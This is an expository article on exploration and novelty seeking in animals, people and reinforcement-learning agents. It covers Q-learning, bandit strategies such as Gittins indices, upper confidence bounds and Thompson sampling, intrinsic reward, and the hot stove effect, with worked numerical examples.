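# Exploration drives and novelty seeking in biological and artificial learners

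## What reward, exploration and novelty mean for a learner

An animal has found one good feeding place in a valley but has seen little of the rest. Each morning it can return there or look elsewhere. People who study learning call the first choice exploitation, which is acting on the best current estimate, and the second exploration, which is acting to find out more. The two compete because a morning spent on one can't be spent on the other. Humans face the same problem when they choose between a favourite restaurant and a new one. *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (2020) notes that a systematic strategy for this problem is surprisingly hard to design. Researchers have applied the same mathematics to foraging animals and computer programs.

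Researchers who study exploration want to explain why an animal would explore when it already has somewhere to eat, and why it might stay put even when exploring would benefit it. An animal that always returns to one clearing may have learned nothing about anywhere else, so its behavior doesn't show that it prefers the clearing. Most of the terms needed to state these questions precisely come from reinforcement learning, which means learning which actions to take from a numerical reward signal received after acting.

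### Reward, value and the Q-learning update

Feedback in reinforcement learning contains less information than in most machine learning. A program that learns to label photographs gets the right answer for each one, whereas a reinforcement learner gets a score only for what it did, not for what it might have done instead. An animal that finds berries in a clearing learns something about the clearing but nothing about the far slope. It needs to explore to find out whether other places are better.

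A state is the situation a learner is in, as far as it matters for what happens next, such as being at the den at dawn. An action is something the learner can do in that state. The reward is a single number that scores what has just happened, and the policy is the rule, often probabilistic, by which the learner chooses an action in each state. Value is the learner's estimate of the total future reward that follows from a state, or from an action taken in it, so a path with no food on it can have a high value if it leads to food. The value of an action in a state is its Q-value, written Q(s,a).

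The learner has to estimate these values from experience. One of the best-known rules for doing so is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. After each action the learner revises one number:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,·) − Q(s,a)]

Here s is the state the learner was in, a the action it took, r the reward that followed and s′ the state it reached. The term max Q(s′,·) is the highest value the learner currently gives to any action in s′. The discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less than immediate reward. So r + γ max Q(s′,·) is a new estimate of what the action was worth, part observation and part guess, and the bracket is the gap between this estimate and the old one. The learning rate α (alpha), also between 0 and 1, sets how much of the gap the learner closes with each update.

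Suppose the way to the clearing crosses a ford. Food in the clearing is worth 6, nothing else earns any reward, all values begin at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. On the first trip, the step from den to ford changes nothing, since it brings no reward and the values at the ford are still 0. The step from ford to clearing ends the trip, and its value rises to 3, halfway from 0 to 6. On the second trip, the value of the step to the ford rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 = 1.35. With repetition, the step to the ford settles at 5.4 and the step to the clearing at 6, so value has spread backwards from the food along the path. The value of climbing the far slope stays at 0, even if there is food there, because the learner hasn't climbed it and the rule updates only the value of the action just taken.

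Q-learning provably converges to the correct values if α follows a suitable schedule and the learner keeps trying every action in every state, but the update rule does not ensure this continued exploration.

### Greedy, ε-greedy and softmax choice

The textbook chapter *Learning to Act* points out that Q-learning does not specify what the learner should do. The learner also needs a separate rule for turning values into choices.

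The simplest rule is greedy choice, which means always taking the action with the highest value. After two trips to the clearing, a greedy animal compares the ford's value of 1.35 with the slope's value of 0, so it goes to the ford and will do the same tomorrow.

An ε-greedy learner (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) acts greedily most of the time, but with a small probability ε it picks an action at random. If ε is 0.1 and there are two ways out of the den, the animal climbs the slope on 5% of mornings, because half of its random picks are the ford, which it would have chosen anyway.

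Softmax choice makes the probability of each action depend on its value:

P(a) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/τ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the actions b available to the learner, so that the probabilities add up to one. The temperature τ (tau) sets how much differences in value affect the choice. Once the ford has reached its settled value of 5.4, an animal climbs the slope on under half a percent of mornings at τ = 1, about 6% at τ = 2 and about 25% at τ = 5. Policy entropy measures how spread out the choices are. It is high when a policy divides its choices evenly and near zero when it almost always picks the same action.

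The two rules treat bad options very differently. If the den had a third exit, over a cliff, with a value of −20, an ε-greedy animal would take it exactly as often as the slope, while a softmax animal with τ = 2 would practically never take it.

### Random and directed exploration

ε-greedy and softmax choice both explore through noise. This random exploration takes no account of how much the learner knows. The far slope has a value of 0 because the animal has never been there. A bare hillside it has searched a hundred times also has a value of 0, so under softmax the animal chooses the two equally often.

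Directed exploration distinguishes the two because the learner also weighs how uncertain each estimate is. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* (2026) explains that modellers often approximate this uncertainty by counting how many times the learner has tried the option. Directed exploration usually works through an exploration bonus, an amount added to the reward or value of little-tried options so that the learner tries them. The slope would get a large bonus and the hillside almost none.

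People appear to use both directed and random exploration. *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* (2020) reports that early research found people choosing options in proportion to expected value, and that later studies found they also use uncertainty. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* (2020) describes the mixture as an "information bonus" for unknown options together with variability in behaviour, perhaps from random processes in the brain. Some causal evidence suggests that these are separate mechanisms. In *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random*, Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017) used magnetic stimulation to inhibit an area at the front of the right side of the brain, which reduced directed exploration but left random exploration unchanged. This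 result counts against treating all exploration as noise, though the evidence for separate mechanisms would be stronger alongside an intervention that affected only random exploration, since directed exploration might just be easier to disrupt.

### Novelty, surprise and information gain

A bonus for the unfamiliar requires a measure of unfamiliarity. There are several, and writers often conflate them. Novelty is how rarely the learner has encountered a state, regardless of what it expected. Surprise is how far an observation departs from what the learner predicted. Information gain is how much an observation changes the learner's model of the world.

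Suppose a fair coin lands heads on its thousandth flip. The learner has already seen heads about five hundred times, so the outcome has almost no novelty. A standard measure of surprise is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the learner gave to the outcome. The learner gives heads a probability of about one half, so the surprisal is about −log₂(½), or 1 bit. It will stay at about 1 bit however many more flips the learner sees. Information gain measures how much the flip changes the learner's beliefs about the coin. If the learner began by considering every possible bias equally likely, the first flip shifts those beliefs by about 0.28 bits and the thousandth by about 0.0007.

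So far, novelty and information gain have decreased together, but this changes if the learner records the flips forty at a time. There are about a trillion possible runs of forty flips, so almost every run is new to the learner. Each run is also very surprising, at about 40 bits, but the learner gains almost no information about the coin from it.

A learner's behaviour therefore depends on which measure it pursues. *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) discusses the standard example of a television screen showing "snow", where every frame is improbable but a human viewer is soon bored. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains that artificial learners that seek information gain also lose interest in such a source eventually, whereas those that seek novelty or surprise stay attracted.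 Engineers call it the noisy-TV problem when a curious learner stays with a source of endless randomness that teaches it nothing useful.

Novelty and surprise can also occur separately. If the animal meets its sibling in the clearing at an hour when the sibling is always asleep, the meeting is surprising but the sibling is not novel. If it has smelled water beyond the ridge and crosses over to find a stream, the stream is novel but hardly surprising. *Novelty is not surprise* (2021) formally defines surprise as a property of a transition, given the learner's previous state and action, and novelty as a property of the state itself. Barto and his co-authors add that detecting novelty requires searching a memory, while detecting surprise requires a predictor. They also warn that experimental results on the brain often cannot show which of the two is involved.

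The vocabulary is not standard. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) lists 18 mathematical definitions of surprise, some of which measure the change in belief, also called information gain. Anyone who reads that curious agents "seek surprise" has to check which quantity the researchers computed.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic reward

The idea that a learner might find something rewarding merely because it is new came out of a dispute in mid-twentieth-century psychology. Barto (2012) recounts in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that Clark Hull's drive theory traced all behaviour to bodily needs. In this theory, a deficit such as hunger produces a drive, the drive energises behaviour, and whatever reduces the drive acts as a reward. Anything that regularly accompanies such a reward becomes rewarding too, which Hull called secondary reinforcement.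 On this account, an animal explores because exploring has previously led to food or relief from pain.

Later observations did not fit this account well. In 1950 Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work for hours at mechanical puzzles with no food or other reward. Other experimenters found that, under certain conditions, hungry rats would explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat, and that rats would cross electrified grids to reach such a space. Monkeys pressed a bar to look out of a window.

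Barto reports two findings that make it hard to defend Hull by arguing that adult monkeys learned to like puzzles because handling things had often come before eating. First, children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring brings rewards. Second, a secondary reward stops motivating animals unless it continues to be paired with the primary reward, but the opportunity to explore keeps motivating them without such pairing. Daniel Berlyne, the psychologist who worked most closely on curiosity, concluded that exploration was unlikely to derive from hunger, thirst, sexual appetite, pain or fear.

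Some of Hull's successors tried to keep the theory by adding more drives. Harlow proposed one for manipulation, and Montgomery proposed one for exploration. Robert White objected in 1959 that these were not real drives, because no bodily deficit causes them and no act ends them as eating ends hunger. An exploring animal also seeks novelty, so it seems to find an increase in the supposed drive rewarding, whereas Hull's principle requires a decrease.

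Berlyne held that a moderate amount of novelty is the most rewarding and that beyond it novelty becomes unpleasant. *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* (Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes, 2016) describes a large body of experiments on neophilia, approaching new things in preference to familiar ones, and an equally large one on neophobia, avoiding new things. Both include experiments on rats and human adults.

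The distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic reward survived the dispute. Extrinsic reward is reward for outcomes that serve the task or, in animals, fairly direct needs such as food. Intrinsic reward is reward that a learner generates for itself for events such as meeting something new or learning something. Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that both kinds are internal in animals, in the sense that the animal's own nervous system produces every reward signal. When an animal eats a berry, the number r in the Q-learning update corresponds to that signal, not to the berry. The same is true when the animal sees a new place, so the two kinds of reward can't be told apart by whether they come from outside or inside the animal.

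The learning rule works the same way whatever the source of the reward signal. An engineer can add a number for novelty to the number for food and pass the sum to the update as r, without changing anything else. Values then spread backwards from new places just as they do from feeding places. Singh and colleagues conclude that no sharp computational line separates the two kinds of reward, and that they differ in degree, according to how directly the rewarded behaviour affects survival and reproduction. Eating has a fairly direct effect, while climbing a slope to see what is there has a much less direct one, because any benefit depends on what the animal finds and whether it later uses it.

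## Why an untried option can be the better choice

An untried option can be the better choice even when a learner expects a smaller reward from it than from a familiar one. If it turns out well, the learner can choose it again, and if it turns out badly, the learner can usually return to the familiar one. The value of trying the untried option depends on how many choices remain.

### The value of information in two choices

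Suppose a known option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.55 and otherwise gives nothing. An untried option also gives 1 or nothing. Its probability of reward is fixed but unknown to the learner, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Those values average 0.5, so a learner with one choice left should take the known option.

With two choices left, taking the known option twice yields 1.10 on average. Trying the new one first yields 0.5 on the first choice, plus something that depends on the result. If the new option pays, the learner's estimate of its chance rises to 2/3, and the learner takes it again. If it doesn't pay, the estimate falls to 1/3, and the learner goes back to the known option. (Bayes' rule here gives an estimate of successes plus one, divided by tries plus two.) Each result happens half the time, so the total is

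0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.55 ≈ 1.108

Trying the unknown option first lowers the expected reward on that choice by 0.05, from 0.55 to 0.5. Half the time, the try succeeds and raises the expected reward on the second choice from 0.55 to 0.667. This gives an average gain of about 0.058, which is the value of the information. If the try fails, the learner loses nothing further because it can return to the known option. Zhou and Bornstein (2024) describe this more generally as a learner weighing what it gives up by sampling against the change in future expected value that comes from greater certainty.

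The margin is thin. If the known option pays with probability p, the two plans break even when 2p = 0.5 + 1/3 + 0.5p, which gives p ≈ 0.556. With more choices left, the learner has more occasions to use good news, so the break-even point rises. Working backwards from the last choice gives these values:

| Choices left | Known payoff at which trying the new option breaks even |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 |
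| 2 | 0.556 |
| 3 | 0.591 |
| 5 | 0.636 |
| 10 | 0.698 |

So with ten choices left, a learner should choose an untried option with an expected reward of 0.5 over one known to yield 0.69. An observer who compared only the expected rewards would think the learner liked novelty for its own sake. Fox, Dan and colleagues (2020) report in *Exploration* that participants likewise explore more when many trials remain than when only one does.

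### Many options and the Gittins index

The general problem is called the multi-armed bandit, after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The learner picks one machine at a time and sees only that machine's payout. Working backwards from the last choice to find the best strategy soon becomes impractical, because the number of possible combinations of results grows very quickly as machines are added.

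John Gittins found a way to avoid this problem in the 1970s. His method assigns each option a number, now called the Gittins index, that depends only on that option. For a bandit, the index is the guaranteed payoff per choice at which the learner would be indifferent between taking the guarantee and continuing with the uncertain option. This is the break-even point from the table, but with a discount factor instead of a fixed number of choices. For the untried option above, the index is about 0.70 at a discount factor of 0.9 and about 0.87 at 0.99.

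An option that is unlikely to succeed can be worth trying first because the safer options will still be available afterwards. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) gives an example in which a player already has a prize of 10 and can pay 1 to open either of two closed boxes. Box A holds 14 half the time, box B holds 18 one time in five, and otherwise they are empty. The player may open both but keeps only one prize. If the player could open only one box, A would be better, with an expected value after fees of 11 against 10.6. Because the player can open the other box if the first disappoints, it is better to start with B, for an expected 11.4 against 11.3. The boxes' Gittins indices are 13 for B and 12 for A, so the player can find the right order by comparing the indices instead of whole plans.

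Always taking the option with the highest index is optimal when four conditions hold. The learner must know the correct prior probabilities. The options must be independent, so that trying one reveals nothing about another. An option must not change while the learner isn't choosing it. Finally, either the learner must discount future reward or the process must be certain to end through the options' own progress. A fixed number of choices doesn't generally meet this last condition, because each choice brings the end nearer for every option at once. Scully and Terenin call the theorem "rather fragile", though they argue that the index often remains a good rule where the proof fails.

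Even an optimal learner can permanently abandon the better option. At a discount factor of 0.9, a single failure lowers the untried option's index from 0.70 to about 0.50. The learner then returns to the known option, whose index is 0.55, and stays with it because its results don't change the learner's estimate of the other option. The abandoned option still has a 20% chance of being better, but on average the learner would lose more reward by checking than it would gain. Learners that don't make this calculation can also fail to go back and check, which produces the hot stove effect, a bias against options that began badly.

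### Regret, upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling

A learner often has no prior it can trust. Researchers then measure its loss during learning as regret, the gap between the best policy's expected reward and the learner's, added up over time. If two options give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, each choice of the worse one adds 0.1 to regret. An ε-greedy learner with ε fixed at 0.1 chooses at random 10% of the time, so it keeps taking the worse option at least 5% of the time, and its regret grows in proportion to the number of choices.

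Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that a learner can do much better than this, but only up to a limit. Their lower bound covers learners whose regret grows slowly in every bandit of a given kind, which excludes a learner that always picks the left-hand machine and happens to be right. Over a large number T of choices, such a learner must take each inferior option, on average, at least about

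ln T / [μ ln(μ/μ\*) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − μ\*))]

times, where μ is the inferior option's chance of paying and μ\* is the best option's. The denominator measures how easily results tell the two apart. For 0.5 against 0.6, the formula gives about 450 tries in 10,000 choices, and for 0.5 against 0.9 only about 18. These figures are approximate, since the theorem concerns growth as T becomes very large. It implies that a consistently good learner never stops exploring, although it explores less and less often.

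The upper-confidence rule achieves logarithmic growth without a prior. The learner tries everything once and then always takes the option with the highest score:

mean payoff so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of choices so far and n is the number of times the learner has tried that option. Suppose that after 100 choices one option has averaged 0.6 over 90 tries and another 0.4 over 10. Their scores are about 0.92 and 1.36, so the learner chooses the second. An option's bonus shrinks when the learner tries it and slowly grows while the learner chooses others, so the learner eventually returns to every option.

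Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Paul Fischer proved in 2002 that, for fixed payoff distributions between 0 and 1, the rule's regret stays below a multiple of ln T plus a constant. The multiple is large. For the options paying 0.6 and 0.5, the bound over 10,000 choices is about 737, while a learner that always took the worse option would lose only 1,000. The rule usually does far better than the bound in practice, but the proof gives little information about short runs.

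Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, makes choices more random when the learner is less certain. The learner keeps a probability distribution over each option's value, draws one value from each distribution and takes the option with the highest draw. In the opening example, it would try the new option 45% of the time, which is the probability that the option's chance of paying off exceeds 0.55. That probability would fall to about 20% after one failure, or rise to about 70% after one success. Researchers later proved that, for payoffs of 1 or nothing, the regret of Thompson sampling matches the Lai–Robbins bound as T grows.

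Neither rule accounts for how many choices remain. On the last choice, the upper-confidence learner still takes an option it has never tried, and Thompson sampling does so 45% of the time in the example, though neither can use what it learns. Both can also miss useful information when getting it brings no reward. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues note in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) that in problems with more complex information structures, a learner can explore much more efficiently than either method does. For example, if a signpost shows which of a hundred paths leads to food, Thompson sampling would never read it, because reading is not the most rewarding action under any draw.

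### Exploring over many steps

In a bandit, a choice doesn't change which options are available next, so Fox and colleagues point out that researchers can't use bandit experiments to study how an action affects exploration in the long term. For example, a wildlife photographer may learn nothing from climbing down a tree but do it to reach another part of the forest.

A learner might face a path of 20 steps, with two actions at each. One action moves it forward, the other sends it back to the start, and the only food is at the end. If it acts at random, it reaches the food with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about once in a million attempts. With ten more steps, it would succeed about once in a billion. ε-greedy and softmax choice don't help, because every estimated value is 0 until the first success, so both methods still choose at random. If moving forward also brings a small penalty, they do worse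 than random play, because the estimates then favour the wrong action. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) presents a similar chain, in which the regret of both methods grows exponentially with the number of states.

A learner that plans its exploration can solve the 20-step path with at most 20 failed trips. It remembers what it has tried, walks to the furthest point it has reached and takes an action that is new there, so each wrong action uses up only one trip.

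Osband and colleagues call this deep exploration, in which the learner considers both what an action reveals immediately and how it affects later opportunities to learn. They contrast it with myopic exploration, which considers only immediate information. Once the first ten steps are familiar, a myopic learner has no reason to set out, because the next step would teach it nothing new. A deep explorer will take several steps that teach it nothing, or even lower its reward, to reach an informative one.

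One method extends Thompson sampling to whole plans. At the start of each attempt, the learner draws one complete set of values that is plausible given its experience, then takes the action with the highest value at each step. An action it knows little about sometimes gets a high value in the draw. This also raises the values of the earlier actions that lead to it, so the learner heads for it from the start. The learner has to keep the same draw for the whole attempt, because a new draw at every step could send it back and forth.

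For a version that stores a separate value for every state and action, they prove that expected regret grows, up to logarithmic factors, no faster than H√(SAHL). Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the length of an attempt and L the number of attempts. Regret therefore still grows with the length of the path, but no longer exponentially. The result is for regret averaged over an assumed range of environments and doesn't extend to their neural-network version, for which the evidence comes from simulations.

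### When exploring does not pay

All these arguments assume that a learner loses only one payoff when an option fails. Suppose instead that failure on the untried option is fatal, while failure on the known one is harmless. With N choices left, half of all learners that start with the new option die immediately, earning nothing, and the survivors can't earn more than N. The average across both groups is therefore at most 0.5N, compared with 0.55N for staying with the known option. A longer future made exploring more attractive in the earlier example, but here exploring is worse however many choices remain. A learner facing possible irreversible harm needs a source of information other than trial, such as watching others or built-in wariness.

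Exploring is also a poor choice when most unknown options are bad. Suppose 19 in 20 give a reward with probability 0.1 and the remaining one with probability 0.9. A first try yields 0.14 on average, which is 0.41 less than the known option. Even if one try revealed which kind the option was, the learner would gain 0.35 per later choice only one time in twenty. It would need 24 further choices to make up the average loss, and more in practice, since one result can't reliably show which kind the option is. The upper-confidence rule still requires trying every option once, so a learner with a thousand such options and a few hundred choices would use all its choices on first tries, mostly of bad options.

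A changing world can strengthen the case for exploration by making old knowledge unreliable. An option that the learner rejected long ago may deserve another try, but methods designed for a fixed world test rejected options less and less often. At the Lai–Robbins rate for payoffs of 0.6 and 0.5, a learner tests the worse option about once in 200 choices by its ten-thousandth choice, and about once in 20,000 by its millionth. If the worse option improved at that point, the learner could take a very long time to find out.

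But change also makes discoveries outdated. In the two-choice example, suppose the new option's chance might be redrawn at random before the second choice. If the probability of a redraw is 0.1 or higher, trying the new option no longer has an advantage. The case for continued exploration is therefore strongest when the world changes often enough that rejected options may have improved, but slowly enough for a learner to benefit from what it finds.

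### Which unfamiliar things should attract a learner

Bandit theory gives rules for when to try something unfamiliar, but a curious person faces far more unfamiliar things than anyone could investigate. Some psychologists hold that people are most curious about the newest things. Others say people prefer moderately complex things that they partly understand. Dubey and Griffiths, in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, argue that each preference is right in a different kind of environment.

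In their model, a learner will earn a reward in the future whenever it meets something and knows the correct response. Its confidence in its response grows with exposure h as c = 1 − exp(−λh), where λ is how easily the thing can be learned. If p is the probability of meeting it again, the value of knowing about it is p × c. The learner should explore whatever raises this value fastest, so curiosity should follow the rate of increase:

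curiosity = λ p exp(−λh)

If past exposure doesn't predict future encounters, p doesn't depend on h, and curiosity is highest for new things, at h = 0. If the learner will mostly meet what it has met before, p is proportional to h, and curiosity is proportional to h × exp(−λh). Curiosity is then zero for new things, because they are unlikely to come up again. For example, a resident of San Francisco has little reason to wonder about the weather in Kakamega, Kenya, until they get a job offer there. Curiosity is also low for very familiar things, about which there is little left to learn, and it peaks at h = 1/λ, where confidence is about 63%.

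In one experiment, 253 people rated their confidence on each of 40 trivia questions, then chose which answers to reveal, waiting ten seconds for each one. Afterwards they could earn money by answering ten of the questions. One group knew that the ten would be drawn at random, and they revealed more answers the less confident they were. The other group knew that questions they had felt confident about were more likely to appear, and they mostly revealed answers on which their confidence was moderate. The answers people chose to reveal therefore depended on which questions they expected to face.

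A second experiment used three games in which participants had to find key sequences of one, three or six presses. In the basic version, people spent most of their practice on the middle game. They switched to the hardest when they had more initial exposure to all three, or when they learned that the hardest had an 80% chance of appearing in the paid round.

These results are good evidence that people choose sensibly what to find out when the information will help them earn a reward. They are weaker evidence about curiosity in the everyday sense, since everyone was working towards a bonus. Dubey and Griffiths deliberately count all information-seeking as curiosity, whatever the motive. They also note that their problem has no conflict between exploring and exploiting, because their learner only decides what to find out about.

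### Seeking information for its own sake

Kobayashi and Ravaioli (2019) cite studies showing that humans and other animals also reliably prefer to have information they can't use, and argue that theories which value information by the reward it brings can't explain this. *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma* (Peterson and Verstynen, 2022), a preprint without peer review, claims that the dilemma arises only because theorists treat exploration as a means to reward, and that curiosity alone is sufficient for all exploration.

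One approach treats information value E and reward R as separate and equally important goals. E measures how much an observation changes the learner's memory. It is never negative, and with repetition it falls below a "boredom" threshold η. At each step the learner pursues whichever goal has the larger value. In the simulated version, it seeks reward if the last R was at least the last E minus η, and otherwise seeks information. This kind of switching is provably optimal for maximising the sum, over time, of the larger of E and R.

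That is a different objective from the one in the bandit theorems. In an earlier version of the preprint, Peterson and Verstynen (2019) defined "optimal" as maximising rewards while minimising regrets, but the proof doesn't establish optimality in that sense. In the 2022 version, they acknowledge that they have replaced an unsolvable problem with a related one that can be solved. They explain that they did this partly because of a proof that exploring an uncertain world with a specific goal always carries some regret. But regret depends only on what a learner chooses. A bee that visits a poor flower loses the same nectar whether it was seeking nectar or knowledge, so the Lai–Robbins bound applies to curious learners too.

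In the two-choice example, the objectives favor different options. One try of the new option provides about 0.28 bits of expected information. A learner that compares this number directly with the known option's expected reward of 0.55 chooses the known option, although trying the new one would earn slightly more over the two choices. If every success paid 0.2 instead of 1, the known option would be worth 0.11 and the same learner would explore, even on its last choice. Scaling all payoffs by the same factor does not change the best plan for a learner that wants reward.

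Once E falls below the boredom threshold η, a learner with no negative rewards seeks only reward from then on. If the threshold is fixed, the learner stops exploring after a limited number of tries, however many choices it goes on to make. By the Lai–Robbins result, a consistently good learner must keep exploring as T grows, so this one will sometimes settle on the wrong option and never correct the mistake. Lowering the threshold as the number of choices rises might avoid this, but then the amount of curiosity would again depend on how useful it is for getting reward. Peterson and Verstynen say they can't yet derive the right threshold for a given environment.

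Their simulations are more favourable. The curious learner matched or beat seven alternatives on bandit tasks, mostly by small margins. It had a clear advantage when the best option gave poor rewards for the first 20 trials, because those rewards didn't deter it, while the alternatives did little better than chance. It also did much better across 1,000 randomly chosen settings, but the ranges weren't comparable. The temperature of several alternatives could vary from 0.001 to 1,000, which covers almost random and almost greedy behaviour, while η never exceeded 0.01. The upper-confidence alternative also differed from the standard rule, because it added the bonus twice, to the reward it learned from and again when choosing.

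The simulations support seeking information directly as a way to explore, which bandit theory already allows, but they don't show that the information's usefulness for earning reward is irrelevant. The finding that people explore more when more trials remain is evidence against that claim, because the simulated rule doesn't depend on the number of trials left. The taste for useless information is evidence for a separate drive, but a drive can operate independently of expected reward and still be strongest where information tends to lead to reward.

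## How learning from reward narrows behaviour to familiar rewarding states

A learner that only pursues the highest estimated reward often returns to the same few places, even though its learning rule doesn't count past visits or reward it for returning. Behaviour narrows because the learner's choices determine what it can learn about next.

### Value spreads only from experience

Suppose a path forks, with a reward of 1 at the end of the left branch and 10 at the end of the right. Each trip ends at the reward, all Q-values begin at 0 and the learning rate α is 0.1. On its first trip, a greedy learner has no reason to favour either branch and happens to go left. The update raises the value of going left from 0 to 0.1, while the value of going right stays at 0. The learner therefore goes left again, which raises the left value to 0.19. Over many trips the left value settles near 1, and the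 learner never goes right because that value remains 0.

The learner keeps choosing the left branch because that branch has a higher value, not because it is familiar. If the branch had given a reward of −1 instead of +1, its value would have fallen to −0.1, and the learner would have gone right on the second trip despite having tried only the left. A greedy learner stays with the first option that beats its starting value, however much better the other options are.

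Occasional random choices solve the problem at a single fork. With ε = 0.05 and two actions, an ε-greedy learner tries the right branch on average once in 40 visits. One try is enough here because it raises the right branch's estimated value from 0 to 1.0, while the left branch's estimate only approaches 1 from below. If the reward on the right were 5, one try would raise the estimate to 0.5, and the learner would go back to the left. It would then need three tries in total, which take about 120 visits on average.

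As on the 20-step path in the previous section, random choices rarely reach a distant reward, and learning about a small reward nearby makes them even less likely to. Suppose the reward of 10 lies five steps off the usual route, and at each of those steps the action with the highest value leads back to the reward of 1. The learner must depart from its greedy action five times in a row, which has a probability of (1/40)⁵ and so takes about 100 million attempts on average. A learner that chose entirely at random would succeed about once in 32 attempts, or about three million times as often.

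Different starting values change the outcome at the original fork, even for a learner that is always greedy. Suppose all values begin at 20. A first trip to the left lowers the left value to 18.1, so the learner goes right twice, which lowers the right value to 19 and then to 18.1. Both branches keep giving less reward than the learner predicts, so it keeps switching between them while the left value falls towards 1 and the right value towards 10. On the learner's eighth trip to the left, its fifty-third overall, the left value drops to about 9.2. The right value never falls below 10, so the learner goes right from then on.

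A starting value well below 20 can also make the learner explore. If all values begin at 2, one trip to the left lowers the left value to 1.9, so the learner tries the right, and the right value rises to 2.8. But if they begin at 0.5, one trip to the left raises the left value to 0.55 and the learner stays there. The learner looks elsewhere only if the familiar reward is lower than the value it assumes for places it hasn't tried.

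### The hot stove effect

A learner that has tried everything can still narrow its behaviour too far if rewards vary by chance. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) showed that repeating successful actions produces a bias against any option that looks worse at first than it really is. They called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's observation that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a hot one again, but will never sit on a cold one either. The bias affects risky options, which sometimes start badly by chance, and novel ones, such as a skill that brings little reward until the learner has practised it.

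The bias can appear even if a learner only samples an option less often, rather than avoiding it completely. For example, an animal that prefers one plant may still come across another while searching, and so continue to sample it occasionally. Denrell (2024) analyses this case in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, using an option whose payoffs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner draws two payoffs, then draws ten more if their average is positive and one more if it is not. It then averages all the payoffs it has drawn.

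The learner treats every payoff equally, yet its final average is −0.141 in expectation. Denrell reports that the average is negative in 58.7% of cases, although an exact calculation gives 58.5%. In general, let k be the number of first draws, h the number of further draws after a good start, l the number after a bad one, c the dividing line between the two and σ the standard deviation of the payoffs. With a true mean of 0,

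E[final average] = −σ√k (h − l) / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)] × exp(−c²k / 2σ²)

The bias arises because later draws dilute a good start much more than a bad one. Suppose one learner averages +1 on its first two draws and so takes ten more. Those ten average 0 in expectation, so its expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. Another learner averages −1 on its first two draws and takes only one more, so its expected final average is −2/3. Across all learners, the average good start is about 0.56 and the average bad start about −0.56. Later draws shrink these to 0.09 and −0.38. Good and bad starts are equally common, so the overall average is halfway between these two values, at −0.141.

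Denrell proves that the expected average falls below the true mean for any payoff distribution if the learner always keeps sampling and takes more samples after a better start. The same holds if the learner gives more weight to recent payoffs, as the Q-learning update does. A learner that sampled more after a bad start would have the opposite bias. The bias grows in proportion to σ, so it affects options with variable payoffs but not those with fixed payoffs. It disappears if the learner eventually takes many samples of every option.

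A Bayesian learner allows for how little evidence it has after a bad start, which removes the bias from the average estimate but still leaves more learners with low estimates than high ones. Take the untried option from the previous section, whose chance of paying is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose each learner tries it once, and tries it a second time only if the first try pays. Half of the learners fail, stop and estimate the chance at 1/3. Of the rest, two thirds succeed again and estimate 3/4, while one third fail and return to 1/2. These estimates average 0.5, which matches the option's average chance of paying, but half of the learners believe the option is worse than average and only a third believe it is better.

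Denrell proves this in general for normally distributed payoffs and priors. If the payoffs and the prior both have a variance of 1, his two-then-ten-or-one policy leaves 53.4% of Bayesian learners with a belief below the prior mean. The share rises to 57.7% if the payoff variance is 5. Beliefs still balance on average, because learners below the prior mean have made few observations and hold mild beliefs, while those above it have made many and hold stronger ones. If researchers asked people only whether an option was good or bad, most would still be too negative about it, although none of them had reasoned badly.

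### How a learner comes to avoid risk

The bias affects variable options but not certain ones, so a learner can come to avoid risk without disliking it. Economists and biologists usually explain risk aversion by a curved utility function, in which each extra unit of reward is worth less than the one before. For example, a bee might gain less usable energy from its sixth drop of nectar than from its first. Leslie Real gave bumblebees a choice between blue flowers that always held 2 microlitres of sugar solution and yellow flowers that held 6 microlitres a third of the time and nothing otherwise. The average reward was the same, but the bees made about 85% of their visits to blue flowers.

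In *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002) reproduced this preference in simulated bees that had no curved utility. A small neural network controlled each bee, and 28 genes set the network's wiring, starting weights and learning rule. Each bee foraged for 100 trials, and those that collected more nectar were more likely to become parents. After 500 generations, learning had evolved in five of ten runs. The researchers then gave bees from those runs a new choice between flowers that always held 0.5 microlitres and flowers that held 1 microlitre half the time. The bees clearly preferred the constant flowers.

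During evolution, the constant flower had also been the richer one, so the bees might have inherited a preference for constancy. Niv and colleagues tested this by evolving new populations in a world where every flower of a given colour held the same amount, 0.8 or 0.3 microlitres. These bees also preferred the constant flowers when they first met variable ones.

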